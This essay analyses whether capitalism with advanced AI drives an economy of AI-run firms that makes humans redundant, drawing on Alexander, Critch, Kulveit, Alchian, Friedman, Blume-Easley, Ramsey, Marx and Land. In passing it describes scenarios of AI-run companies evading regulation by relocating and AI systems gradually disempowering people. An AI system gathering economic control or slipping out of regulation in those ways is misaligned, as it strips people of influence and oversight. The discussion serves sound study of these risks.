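# Capital accumulation, AI-run firms and whether humans become economically redundant

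## The argument and its terms

A number of writers on economics and artificial intelligence argue that capitalism, given good enough AI, leads to an economy of firms that AI runs and staffs, and that people then have no necessary place in it. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, sketched such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* in 2016. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the worry from the economy to states and culture. The newest short version comes from a pseudonymous contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*. Put together, the argument has five steps:

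1. Competition pushes an economy toward whatever accumulates capital fastest.
2. AI will come to do each job in a firm more cheaply than a person can, and that includes the managers' jobs.
3. Firms of this kind can trade with one another and invest in one another.
4. So the economy tends toward AI-run firms, meaning firms in which AI makes the management decisions.
5. So people become redundant.

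The main objection is that cheap AI labour would displace people under any economic system. A government ministry has much the same reason as a private firm to prefer software that does a clerk's work for a tenth of the clerk's pay. So does the public authority that decides most investment and production in a planned economy. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) draws on the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich's result that, on one definition, optimising industrial production from the centre is essentially equivalent to letting profit-seeking agents trade in a free market. If that is right, steps 2 and 5 could both be true without capitalism being the cause of the displacement.

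But Kantorovich's result is about the efficient use of inputs, and a planner may care about other things. A ministry can keep its clerks and accept lower output, while a firm that did so in a competitive market would fall behind its rivals (step 1). But Kulveit and colleagues think that governments will also feel pressure to do without people, and that a state that relies on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens have a voice. Some who like the argument already concede part of the objection. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety* describes capitalism as a superhuman optimiser (a system that reliably pushes the world toward outcomes scoring high on some measure). In the commenter's view, it has so far been built out of humans but could come to consist mostly of AI, and no rival system need serve human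 values any better.

### Basic terms

Capitalism is an economic system in which productive property is mostly in private hands, most people work for wages, and firms produce for profit in markets. A firm's profit is the revenue left after it pays for labour, materials and equipment. *Automate the C-Suite* (Weatherby, 2026) summarises the socialist theorist Aaron Benanav's view that capitalism gears everything to profit, whereas a different economy could pursue several goals at once, such as respect for ecological limits and better work. Step 1 depends on this being roughly true of capitalism, because if firms could survive for long while pursuing other goals instead, competition would not push the economy in any particular direction.

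Capital means productive assets (machines, buildings, software, data centres) and the money that can buy them. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* has an added note correcting readers who thought the word meant only money. The physical part matters here because a data centre, unlike money, may be able to do a worker's job.

Capital accumulation is the growth of this stock through reinvested profit and other saving. Suppose a manufacturer makes a profit of $10 million, pays $4 million to shareholders and spends the other $6 million on a new production line. It has accumulated $6 million of capital, less whatever has worn out in the meantime. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) says that accumulation for AI takes the form of robots, data centres and computing power, or compute. Paying for the compute an AI worker runs on is roughly equivalent to paying a human worker's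 wage. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* describes an obedient AI able to do any job as the worker capitalists dream of, because its employer would pay no wages, "just the cost of the computation".

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* uses the simplest accounting, in which the rest goes to the owners of capital. The economist Philip Trammell puts the capital share in the developed world at between 20 and 40 percent historically, which leaves 60 to 80 percent for labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) uses a somewhat different measure and gives a labour share of 52.7 percent for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

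The share was already at a record low "before the AI boom even begins", according to the headline of *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), so that number may not be a sign that the argument is coming true. The article reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI too. Pay can also rise while workers' share falls. Over the year to that quarter, real hourly compensation rose by 0.7 percent while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent.

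### Alexander's battery company

Alexander's example starts with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but everybody connected with it wants something besides profit. Its inventor believes that technology can improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a very big yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice.

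Then the company replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many battery designs, keeps the best and varies them again. It replaces the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program for running businesses. Each decision is good for profit. An algorithm-run venture capital fund then replaces the human owners. Finally, the company stops selling to people and makes batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials between firms. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a whole economy like this, in which algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that supply other algorithm-run companies. He calls such an economy "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless", though it could open mines, build railways and post excellent growth figures.

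A company can save money by dismissing its inventor, its workers and its chief executive, but it cannot dismiss its owners or its customers. Owners leave when somebody buys their shares, and customers leave when they run out of money or other buyers outbid them. The profit motive therefore explains the first half of the story but not the second, which needs another mechanism. Alexander recognizes this later in the essay, where he suspects that humans would remain the ultimate shareholders and that firms serving only one another would arise only by accident.

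Alexander did not claim the idea as his own. He called the essay "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land. He understood Land to be saying that the economy itself acquires a kind of agency, but warned that he might be misreading him. A first version had appeared two days earlier in Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a future economy of "ems", software copies of human brains. That version was bleaker. It ended with no humans left, because keeping them would be inefficient. Alexander cut the sentence saying this from the later essay.

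Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrated how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who attend to office relationships often outperform those who attend only to the task. This defends human-like software more than human employees, so it offers little reassurance to people whose jobs are at risk. But it does count against the assumption that competition always produces workers who do nothing but work.

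Alexander did not expect his own scenario to happen. He thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would more likely emerge suddenly from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He wrote that something like his story would follow if powerful AI arrived without emerging so suddenly, the economy grew fast, and ems played no large part in the workforce. In *My AI Opinions*, ten years later, he is pessimistic about jobs but somewhat optimistic about income. In the scenario he finds most likely, AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs arrives in 2031, and more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s. Yet he gives only a 20 percent chance to an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation. This is partly because people with any capital at all, even an index fund in a pension, could become rich, and partly because he expects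 the whole period to end quickly, in abundance or in human extinction.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells a version of the story that starts more slowly, the "Production Web" scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In it, companies hand over one department at a time to AI until the economic system operates without humans. When regulation threatens to interfere, the companies announce plans to move to friendlier countries. This helps step 4, because it suggests why one country's decision to keep people in charge might not hold.

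### Three senses of "redundant"

In the review, Alexander wrote that the economic system now needs humans "only as laborers, investors, and consumers". To be redundant is to have no role that the economy needs filled, and his list suggests that a person can be redundant as a worker, as a buyer, or as an owner and decision-maker. Retired people who live on dividends are already redundant as workers, but shops still need them as customers. In Hanson's book, as Alexander describes it, ordinary humans are too slow to do anything useful but grow fantastically rich because their savings grow along with the economy. Step 1 bears on all three roles because competition would prevent a firm from keeping people on out of loyalty or habit.

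Step 2, the claim that AI gets cheaper at every job, is about people as workers. Managers may be more exposed to replacement than they seem. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models a firm as a hierarchy in which human managers cost more at each higher level. If the cost of AI and the risks of using it are the same at every level, replacing a person saves the most at the top. The theorem identifies a cost incentive and does not predict that the replacement must happen. It also makes a strong assumption about risk, since a bad chief executive can do far more damage than a bad clerk.

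Even if AI-run firms spread, workers may not become redundant. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models competition among firms made up of AI, of humans, and of both. In one case, AI firms enter both markets and all fourteen humans keep their jobs. In another, human-only firms disappear and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero. Much depends on wages, since people remain worth hiring if their pay can adjust to their productivity relative to AI and to the price of compute, and still exceeds what they could get without the job. So step 5 follows from step 4 only with a further claim about wages.

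Whether people are redundant as buyers depends on the trading half of step 3. cousin_it argues that an AI company can consume energy as a person consumes food, take on contracts as a person takes a job, and treat its own growth as the final good that all this production is for. A closed production loop is a group of firms that supply one another with everything they need and sell nothing to human consumers. Alexander's review argued that the economy is already partway to such a loop because most consumers are companies, governments and organisations, but Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 percent of US gross domestic product. Both can be right, because GDP counts final purchases and excludes the materials and services that firms buy from one another and use up in production. The 70 percent figure is more relevant here, since much of that trade between firms ultimately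 supplies households.

People who lose their work can also lose their place as buyers. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but loses only a fraction of the sales that disappear when its former workers stop spending, because its rivals lose the rest. Every firm therefore automates more than is good for all of them together, even when they all foresee the fall in demand. This is in tension with cousin_it's picture, because the trap hurts firms only if they still need human customers. If AI firms can replace the lost sales by buying from each other, they avoid the harm, but their former workers are still worse off.

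People as owners and decision-makers are the hardest case, because the two roles can be separated. An AI chief executive takes over decisions without changing who owns the shares. Even a fully automated firm, an AI-run firm with no human workers, could pay its dividends to human shareholders. The investing half of step 3 bears on ownership. Today some of the saving that pays for new machines comes out of wages, and automation that moves too fast can shrink the income that finances it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies when income from capital and AI becomes enough to pay for further automation on its own, a state it calls "automation breakaway". Beyond that point the economy could do without workers' savings, but someone would still own the income.

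The value of that ownership depends on what one thinks the economy is for. *The benevolence of the butcher* proposes an alternative to step 1, in which a capitalist society serves everyone's wish to live better, weighted roughly by how much capital each person controls. On that view, people with shares keep steering the economy after they stop working, while people with neither wages nor shares have almost no influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that shareholders would keep steering. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. cousin_it doubts that a human owner would make much difference in either case, since competition would force a firm with a few people in charge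 to behave just like a firm with none.

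## How competition favours firms that reinvest their profits

The argument starts from the claim that competition pushes an economy toward whatever accumulates capital fastest. Competition does this through market selection, in which firms and investors that earn or reinvest more than others gain a larger share of resources. Firms have different habits in setting prices, hiring people and buying equipment, and some habits are more profitable than others. A firm with profitable habits can spend the profit on growing, and its rivals may copy it, while one with unprofitable habits loses money until it shrinks or closes. After enough years, most capital belongs to firms with the profitable habits.

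A firm's growth depends as much on the share of its profit it reinvests as on how large the profit is. Suppose two haulage companies, Ash and Birch, start out the same size and both earn 10 percent a year on their capital. Ash reinvests 80 percent of its profit and Birch only 30 percent, so Ash grows by 8 percent a year and Birch by 3 percent. Ash has about 62 percent of their joint capital after ten years, 77 percent after 25 and 91 percent after 50, although it is no better than Birch at moving goods. To grow as fast as Ash while still paying out 70 percent of its profit, Birch would have to earn almost 27 percent a year on its capital.

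Birch's owners may be happy with this. They get bigger dividends than Ash's owners for the first 27 years. They could also use the dividends to buy shares in Ash, and their wealth would then keep growing even though Birch fell behind. So a firm's share of capital and its owners' share can move in different directions.

### Selection without anyone aiming at profit

The American economist Armen Alchian gave the classic account in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that nobody can follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain, because one plan may have a higher average payoff and another a smaller risk of disaster, and there is no fact about which of them is the maximum. But this doesn't matter much for predicting which firms will survive, because a firm survives on the profits it actually makes, whatever its reasons for acting as it did.

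He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, even if the travellers don't know where the petrol is. If the stations were on a different road, the traffic would be there instead, without any traveller having changed course.

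Another of Alchian's examples concerns wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital will still have lower costs, and more of them will survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, even though no employer decided to. Cheap AI would have a similar effect, since it makes human labour relatively expensive, so workers could be displaced even if no employer wanted to get rid of anyone.

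Alchian argued only that a firm has to make a positive profit and do better than its actual rivals, which is a weaker claim than people often attribute to him. He compared this to a race, in which somebody comes first however slowly everyone runs. He also thought luck played a large part. In a thought experiment he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's long life is therefore weak evidence that it has been well run.

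Real managers do not act at random, and Alchian added imitation to his account. Firms copy the pricing rules, accounting ratios and advertising budgets of successful firms, and sometimes an inaccurate copy works better than the original. Imitation can make selection much faster. If Birch copies Ash's payout policy next year, the policy will have spread to their whole industry without either firm closing.

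The economist Edith Penrose objected that selection needs competition, and that competition comes from people who want profits. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, Alchian replied that Penrose had confused the profits firms intend with the profits they realise. This answers her where firms already compete, but somebody still has to found and fund them. Penrose's second objection, which Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* also describes, was that firms try to change the conditions they face, as some of the travellers might by building petrol stations. An economist therefore cannot treat those conditions as fixed and then work out who survives.

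In 1953 Milton Friedman used the same process to defend the common assumption that firms maximise their returns. The paper *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* quotes the central passage. Friedman argued that a business prospers and expands if it behaves in a way that fits maximisation, whether from habit or by chance. Otherwise it loses resources and can survive only through "the addition of resources from outside". He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns, even if no manager tries to.

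Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's, because it holds firms to the standard of "as good as possible" rather than "better than its rivals". cousin_it argues that competition would force a firm with a few people in charge to behave just like a firm with none. That argument depends on something like Friedman's version, because on Alchian's, a firm with human directors can carry on as long as it makes money and its rivals are not much better.

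Sidney Winter made Friedman's claim the subject of his doctoral dissertation, which he finished in 1964. Looking back in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that in his models Friedman's conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru sets out what they were:

- Firms have to keep the same habits for long enough. If a firm sets its prices at random, it may do well this year and grow, but its growth does not make any particular way of pricing more common.
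- Different rules can produce the same behaviour. A firm that always adds 20 percent to its costs will survive alongside a true profit-maximiser if 20 percent happens to be the best margin at the moment. Only a change in conditions would separate them, and the new conditions would have to last.
- New firms keep arriving. If enough of them have bad habits, those habits can stay common even though they are unprofitable.
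- Growth changes prices. When successful firms expand, they bid up the price of what they buy, and at the new prices they may no longer be the most profitable.

Later work supported the last of these points. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report that Nelson and Winter built a model in which Friedman's conclusion holds, but its prices never change and all its firms have the same technology. When Blume and Easley let prices respond, they found that the economy might never settle and that inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, noted that economists still often quoted Friedman's essay but knew Winter's critique less well.

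AI might weaken the objection that firms' habits don't last long enough for competition to select among them. A firm's routines are partly in the heads of its staff, who forget things and leave, whereas a company could copy management software exactly into a thousand subsidiaries. But if developers replace the underlying model every few months, and the new one makes different decisions, an AI-run firm's habits may last no longer than a human-run firm's.

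### Which investors survive

Firms also grow with other people's money, so it matters which investors end up with most of it. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study an economy with complete markets, meaning that for any possible event, people can buy a claim that pays out if it happens and nothing if it does not. Investors differ in how patient they are and in how accurately they judge the odds. For each investor, Blume and Easley calculate a survival index:

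survival index = log β − Σ p log(p/q)

Here β is the investor's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the investor gives next year's consumption relative to this year's. The sum runs over the possible events, where p is an event's true probability and q is the investor's estimate of it. The sum measures the error in the investor's beliefs and is zero if every estimate is right. If an investor's index is lower than someone else's, that investor's consumption eventually shrinks toward zero.

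Suppose, for example, that the only risk in the economy is the toss of a fair coin once a year, and that investors have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Each investor spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year and invests the rest. For an investor who thinks heads has a 60 percent chance, the error term is about 0.02. This investor bets too much on heads and loses about 2 percent a year, on average, relative to an equally patient investor who knows the coin is fair. Spending 2 percentage points less of their wealth each year would make up for the mistake. If they saved even more than that, they would end up with nearly everything while still being wrong about the coin, and market prices would come to reflect the wrong odds.

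Over a long enough period, the claims that pay out belong to whoever judged the odds correctly, unless that person has spent the money in the meantime. This is because people sell claims on outcomes they do not expect. An investor who is sure that a particular sequence of coin tosses will never occur will sell claims on it to someone who thinks it will.

Neither term in the index measures a desire for profit. Blume and Easley mention work by Bradford DeLong and colleagues in which investors with false beliefs earn higher expected returns because they take extra risks, but a high expected return does not ensure that an investor survives. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends, which is one natural meaning of maximising profit. The firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, so it eventually goes bankrupt when it suffers a run of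 losses that the reserve cannot cover. The first step of the argument is therefore safer if it is about accumulating capital, as in the original wording, than if it is about maximising profit.

Real markets are far from complete. A young accountant, for example, cannot buy a claim that pays out if software takes over accounting in fifteen years. Blume and Easley show that, without a full set of claims, investors with less accurate beliefs can end up with more of the wealth. Suppose some investors are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. An accurate investor sees that the asset is a poor deal and sensibly spends more now and saves less. As a result, the accurate investor's share of wealth shrinks and the optimists come to dominate the market.

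The result can also fail if the economy grows too quickly. Attitudes to risk, which make no difference in the original theorem, then start to matter. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, a paper on asset prices, describes an index in which risk aversion enters through economic growth. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy. In the very fast-growing economy of algorithm-run companies that Alexander imagined, cautious household savers might lose ground even if they were patient and well informed.

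### Firms with AI managers

Suppose a third haulage company, Cedar, replaces its managers with AI. It saves on salaries, so its return rises from 10 to 12 percent, and it reinvests everything. Ash was the thriftier of the first two companies, but if it and Cedar start with equal capital, Cedar has about 86 percent of their combined capital after 50 years.

Cedar's cost advantage probably would not last that long. Ash can use the same software, and once most haulage companies have it, competition will make them pass much of the saving on to customers as lower prices. If Cedar's return falls back to 10 percent and it still reinvests everything, its share after 50 years is about 71 percent, a lead that comes entirely from its payout policy.

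AI managers lower a firm's costs because they have no personal consumption to fund, but they don't determine how much the firm pays its owners in dividends. If Cedar belongs to retired people who live on its dividends, it may reinvest no more than Birch does. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which households own the AI capacity, which grows only as fast as they save. In a simple version of the model, households save a constant share of their income, so a loss in one year leaves them with less to invest. In one example, the loss cuts the next year's AI capacity by 20 percent.

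The assumption that firms reinvest all their profits requires owners who spend almost nothing. A charitable endowment might come close, as might a billionaire who spends only a tiny share of their wealth. An AI system that held assets in its own right would be the extreme case, if the law allowed it. Such an owner has a β close to 1 in the survival index, so it can be badly wrong about the world and still survive. In the coin economy, an owner that spent nothing could believe that a fair coin comes up heads 64 percent of the time and still keep pace with a perfectly accurate investor who spent 4 percent of their wealth a year.

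The theorem does not apply directly here, because Blume and Easley define survival by consumption. An owner that never consumed anything would count as having vanished even if it held nearly all the wealth in the economy. But whether people become redundant depends on who holds the wealth, since the holders decide what to invest in.

### What weakens selection

All of this assumes that rivals can take business from one another. A monopolist can keep expensive or bad human managers as long as no other firm can enter its market. In a market with a few large firms, behaviour that loses money may even help a firm survive. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can give up some profit to hurt its rivals more than it hurts itself, and may outlive them as a result.

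Friedman allowed for an exception, since an unprofitable firm can survive on resources from outside. A government can keep a loss-making railway open for decades, and a wealthy backer can sustain a start-up. Public money could preserve firms that employ people, while investors who believe in AI could keep AI-run firms in business long before they make a profit.

Regulation weakens selection when it imposes the same costs on all competitors. A haulage company that keeps a human director out of principle bears a cost that its rivals avoid, but a law requiring every company to have one would impose that cost on them all. But the rule has to cover all the relevant competitors, because a company abroad that is exempt would still have the advantage. This is why the threat to relocate matters in Critch's scenario.

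Ash's lead over Birch also depends on decades of compounding, and many firms will not last that long. Even if both survive ten years, one disaster that destroys 38 percent of Ash's capital would bring it back level with Birch. Efficiency can make such disasters worse. Tokumaru describes a simulation by Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximising firms earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed simpler rules, mainly because they had no spare margin when demand changed unexpectedly. Selection can also be slow among investors. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that an investor whose beliefs are wrong but close to the truth may hold a significant share of the market for some time before vanishing.

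To test how strong selection is among real firms, economists can measure the productivity of many firms and see how well it predicts which of them grow and survive. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, say that economists have increasingly good theoretical methods for studying economic selection but rarely apply them. Part of the problem is that current methods follow a single characteristic in a single environment, while real firms operate in several markets at once.

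The less direct evidence suggests that selection is often weak or slow. Tokumaru notes that researchers repeatedly find firms that perform differently coexisting in the same environment, which would be surprising if the best ones quickly drove out the rest. Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison fitted models of competition between organisations to a large body of earlier findings. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports that these models took a very long time to approach a steady state, and that a weaker strategy often survived if it had gained enough of a foothold early on. It also describes a model by Jerker Denrell and colleagues in which luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme. Over time, outstanding results in that model come more from luck than from skill, so selection can work against the most skilled firms.

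Size also protects firms. William Barnett argued that large organisations have institutional advantages that keep their failure rates low even when they are weak competitors, and he found that large survivors put less competitive pressure on others. If that carries over to AI, big established companies could keep their human managers for years after software became cheaper, much longer than small firms could.

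## Whether that gives capitalism a goal

Market selection can concentrate capital among people and firms that reinvest, even if nobody intends this. Some writers go further and say that accumulating capital is capitalism's goal. Whether they are right depends on how strictly "goal" is defined and on what an economy would do differently if it had another goal.

### Steering without a plan

A chess program has a goal in a fairly literal sense. Its code scores positions, and it searches through many possible moves for those that lead to high scores. A tree contains nothing like this, but it still grows toward its full size after someone saws off a branch.

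The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), distinguishes two ways of optimising. In selection, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. In control, it has only one attempt and has to steer along the way, as a heat-seeking missile does. A controller does not have to contain a description of its target, and Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats that have no explicit target in them. A chess program uses both, since it steers one real game by searching through imagined ones.

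Competition among firms is mostly selection in this sense, with profits and losses as the feedback. It differs from Demski's typical case, in which only the final choice matters and trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. When an airline goes bankrupt, the failure affects its passengers and staff and changes its rivals' profits.

Demski also quotes a stricter definition from a paper on AI systems that learn to optimise, which says an optimiser has to search internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. A haulage company can meet this standard because its directors can write down a profit target and compare plans for reaching it, but a market economy can't because nobody in it keeps a score for the whole economy and compares alternatives. A planned economy comes closer, since Kantorovich's method begins with writing down a quantity to maximise,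 so if a goal has to be represented and planned for, capitalism has less of one than a planned economy does.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* combines the two levels. Managers plan quickly, but their planning needs a goal, and they may be aiming at the wrong one. Bankruptcy slowly weeds out those who are, and it doesn't need a goal to do so.

The researcher Alex Flint sets a weaker requirement in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint calls something an optimising system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points toward a much smaller set of outcomes, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. Builders with a blueprint qualify, because they replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. The tree qualifies too, but balls rolling around a billiard table don't, because a nudge to one ball changes where they come to rest. The target can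 be open-ended. One of Flint's examples is a person working to make money, for whom a higher bank balance is always better.

A market economy plausibly passes Flint's test. Bombing destroyed much of the capital stock of Japan and West Germany in the Second World War, and within about two decades both had far more than before. But the recovery doesn't show what the target was, because families who wanted houses and full shops had reason to rebuild the factories, and so did owners who cared only about accumulating capital. Telling the two apart requires a case where serving consumers and accumulating capital lead to different results.

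### The case for accumulation

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx compares two ways of using money. A farmer sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes, and the process ends there because the farmer wanted the clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity). A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and resells it for £110 follows M–C–M′, where M′ is the original money plus an increment. Exchanging £100 for £100 would be absurd, so the merchant trades only for the extra £10.

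The merchant has no natural stopping point, because £110 is a limited sum just as £100 was, and there is the same reason to turn it into more. Hoarded money stops growing. Marx calls the capitalist "a rational miser", who gets richer by putting money back into circulation while the ordinary miser locks it away. *Capital Volume II* adds a stage for manufacturers, who buy materials and labour, make something worth more than they cost, and sell it.

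Marx then describes value as the active party, changing from money into goods and back while it expands. Micaloni (2024) points out in *Automatic subject* that Marx's term for capital here is "automatic subject". An English translation has the milder phrase "automatically active character". The owner becomes "capital personified", a person whose aim is whatever this circuit requires.

But in Marx's description, people function as capitalists only in so far as getting richer is their sole motive. Nothing in the circuit prevents the merchant from spending the £10 on clothes, and then the money ends up where the farmer's did. Marx has shown that making money has no built-in limit, as Aristotle also thought, but this doesn't establish how many owners keep making it without limit.

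Share prices give managers a reason to keep expanding. A contributor to Salon (2026) argues that a share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors mark it down sharply once the company stops growing. Suppose investors require a return of 8 percent a year and expect a dividend of $5 next year. If they expect dividends to grow by 5 percent a year for ever, the share is worth about $167. If they expect no growth, it is worth $62.50. A chief executive whose company has sold a phone to everybody who wants one has good reason to announce a new product. But investors are paying for future dividends, which they may well intend to spend.

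Nick Land, whom Alexander credited with inspiring his battery company, leaves out the spending. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) contrasts two kinds of feedback. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by correcting any drift. Under capitalism, in Land's account, commerce and industry stimulate each other, and the process runs away. It "grows in order to grow", and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". Urbanomic's *Teleoplexy*, an extract from another of his essays, describes the mechanism in more ordinary economic terms, as the diversion of resources from immediate consumption into better means of production.

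A wildfire also feeds on its own growth, though, and we can predict where it will spread without assuming it has a purpose. Land's claim is also partly true by definition. He writes that anything able to keep feeding the acceleration will necessarily be capital, so a society that accelerated by some other means could not be a counterexample. Epoch Magazine similarly objects that Land treats a historical tendency as a principle about what exists.

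The philosopher Vincent Lê offers a testable version of this claim in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. He suggests that competition compels producers to put "the vast bulk of their profits" into better means of production, until those means become an end in themselves. But the large American companies that William Lazonick examined in *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014) spent 91 percent of their profits on dividends and share buybacks between 2003 and 2012. Some shareholders will have invested that money elsewhere, but the companies evidently survived without keeping it.

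Land concedes a good deal in reply to Lê. He complains that societies all over the world treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, and spend the eggs on other things instead of feeding them back in to "do more capitalism". He sees this as containment, but to someone who doubts that the economy has accumulation as its goal, it looks more like people using the economy to get what they want. He also doesn't think of capital as a single agent. 421's *Nick Land* quotes him as writing that "Capital is essentially capitals", at war with one another.

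### The case for consumption

The main economic argument on the other side is the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in general form in 1951. Suppose that everyone takes prices as given, that there is a market for everything people care about, that nobody harms or helps anyone else except through prices, and that people always want a little more of something. Then, when supply equals demand in every market, no rearrangement could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off.

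In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that, with standard assumptions about people's tastes, such an outcome also maximises a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction:

Σ (1/λ) u(x)

The sum runs over everyone in the economy, where x is what a person consumes, u is the satisfaction they get from it, and λ is the extra satisfaction that one more dollar would bring them. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's satisfaction, so their λ is smaller and their weight in the sum is larger. With logarithmic utility, the weight is proportional to wealth. This is close to the weighting by capital in *The benevolence of the butcher*, except that wealth here includes the present value of a person's future wages.

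That difference matters a great deal for people whose main asset is their work. Suppose a clerk has $20,000 in savings and future wages worth $980,000 today. If AI cuts the value of those wages by 90 percent, the clerk's wealth falls from $1 million to $118,000, and with logarithmic utility the clerk's weight falls in proportion. The market could be as efficient as before while the clerk's wants count for 88 percent less. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an economy will keep serving people who own little. An efficient market would build data centres if an AI system owned most of the wealth and wanted nothing else.

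It also doesn't show that an economy is an optimising system in Flint's sense. The theorem describes an economy at rest, but it doesn't show that prices ever settle there. Herbert Scarf published an example in 1960 in which prices circle for ever. Real markets also routinely break the theorem's assumptions, for instance when a power station's smoke harms people who never bought its electricity.

Still, firms seem to follow the buyers. In early 1942 American car companies switched from civilian cars to tanks and aircraft because the government had banned civilian production and was ordering weapons. Flint would call a system retargetable if a small change could give it a new target. The ban was a large change, but it changed what the industry made while its owners kept investing for profit.

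The welfare theorem covers what an economy produces with its resources. Frank Ramsey's 1928 model of saving deals more directly with why it accumulates any capital at all. In the modern version, households choose how much to consume each year so as to maximise

Σ βᵗ u(c)

where c is consumption in year t and β is the discount factor from the survival index. Whatever they don't consume becomes capital, which raises output in later years. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so the return on capital falls as the stock grows. Households stop adding to the stock when the return, after wear and tear, has fallen to 1/β − 1, because at that point waiting another year is no longer worth it to them. From then on they invest only enough to replace what wears out.

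Suppose households require a return of 3 percent a year to postpone consumption, capital earns a third of all income, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Households end up investing about 21 percent of output and consuming the other 79 percent. An economy that accumulated as much capital as it physically could would invest all its output and consume nothing. It would end up with ten and a half times as much capital and a little over twice the output.

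Actual economies look much more like Ramsey's. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American gross domestic product. Private and public investment together make up a little over a fifth, and most of that only replaces buildings, equipment and software that have worn out or gone out of date. China invests about 40 percent of its output, but the state directs much of that investment, so China is an odd example of how markets allocate output.

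These shares are weaker evidence about the future. Today's firms need workers, and workers have to eat, so some consumption is in effect a cost of production. AI could remove that cost. It could also stop the return on capital from falling, if new machines no longer needed more people to work with them. Suppose the return stayed at 10 percent permanently and households were otherwise as before, with logarithmic utility. They would consume only about 3 of those 10 percentage points and reinvest the other 7. Their consumption would grow by 7 percent a year and their tastes would be unchanged, even though the economy would appear to be accumulating capital for its own sake.

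The model also provides the missing test, a disturbance after which serving consumers and accumulating capital lead to different results. If every household became less patient, they would all save less and the capital stock would settle at a lower level. Accumulation would then be a poor description of the economy's target, because the stock would not recover. But if a few households stayed as patient as before, they would buy what the others sold, and the stock would eventually return to its old level under new owners. Ramsey foresaw this and ended his paper with a society divided into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

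So how much capital an economy ends up with depends on its most patient owners, and the purpose of that capital depends on what they want. In Ramsey's model, the owners want to consume.

### Corporations as slow AIs

Even if the economy has no goal of its own, the firms in it might. Two science fiction writers argued in December 2017 that corporations already behave like the dangerous AI that technologists fear. Stross, in *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called them "very old, very slow" AIs. Companies have different stated goals, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, but Stross argued that they all share an unstated one, to generate revenue. If they fail, they go bust or a bigger company takes them over. He said they keep human employees only while those people do their jobs more efficiently than software, and a board can replace even a chief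 executive who damages the company.

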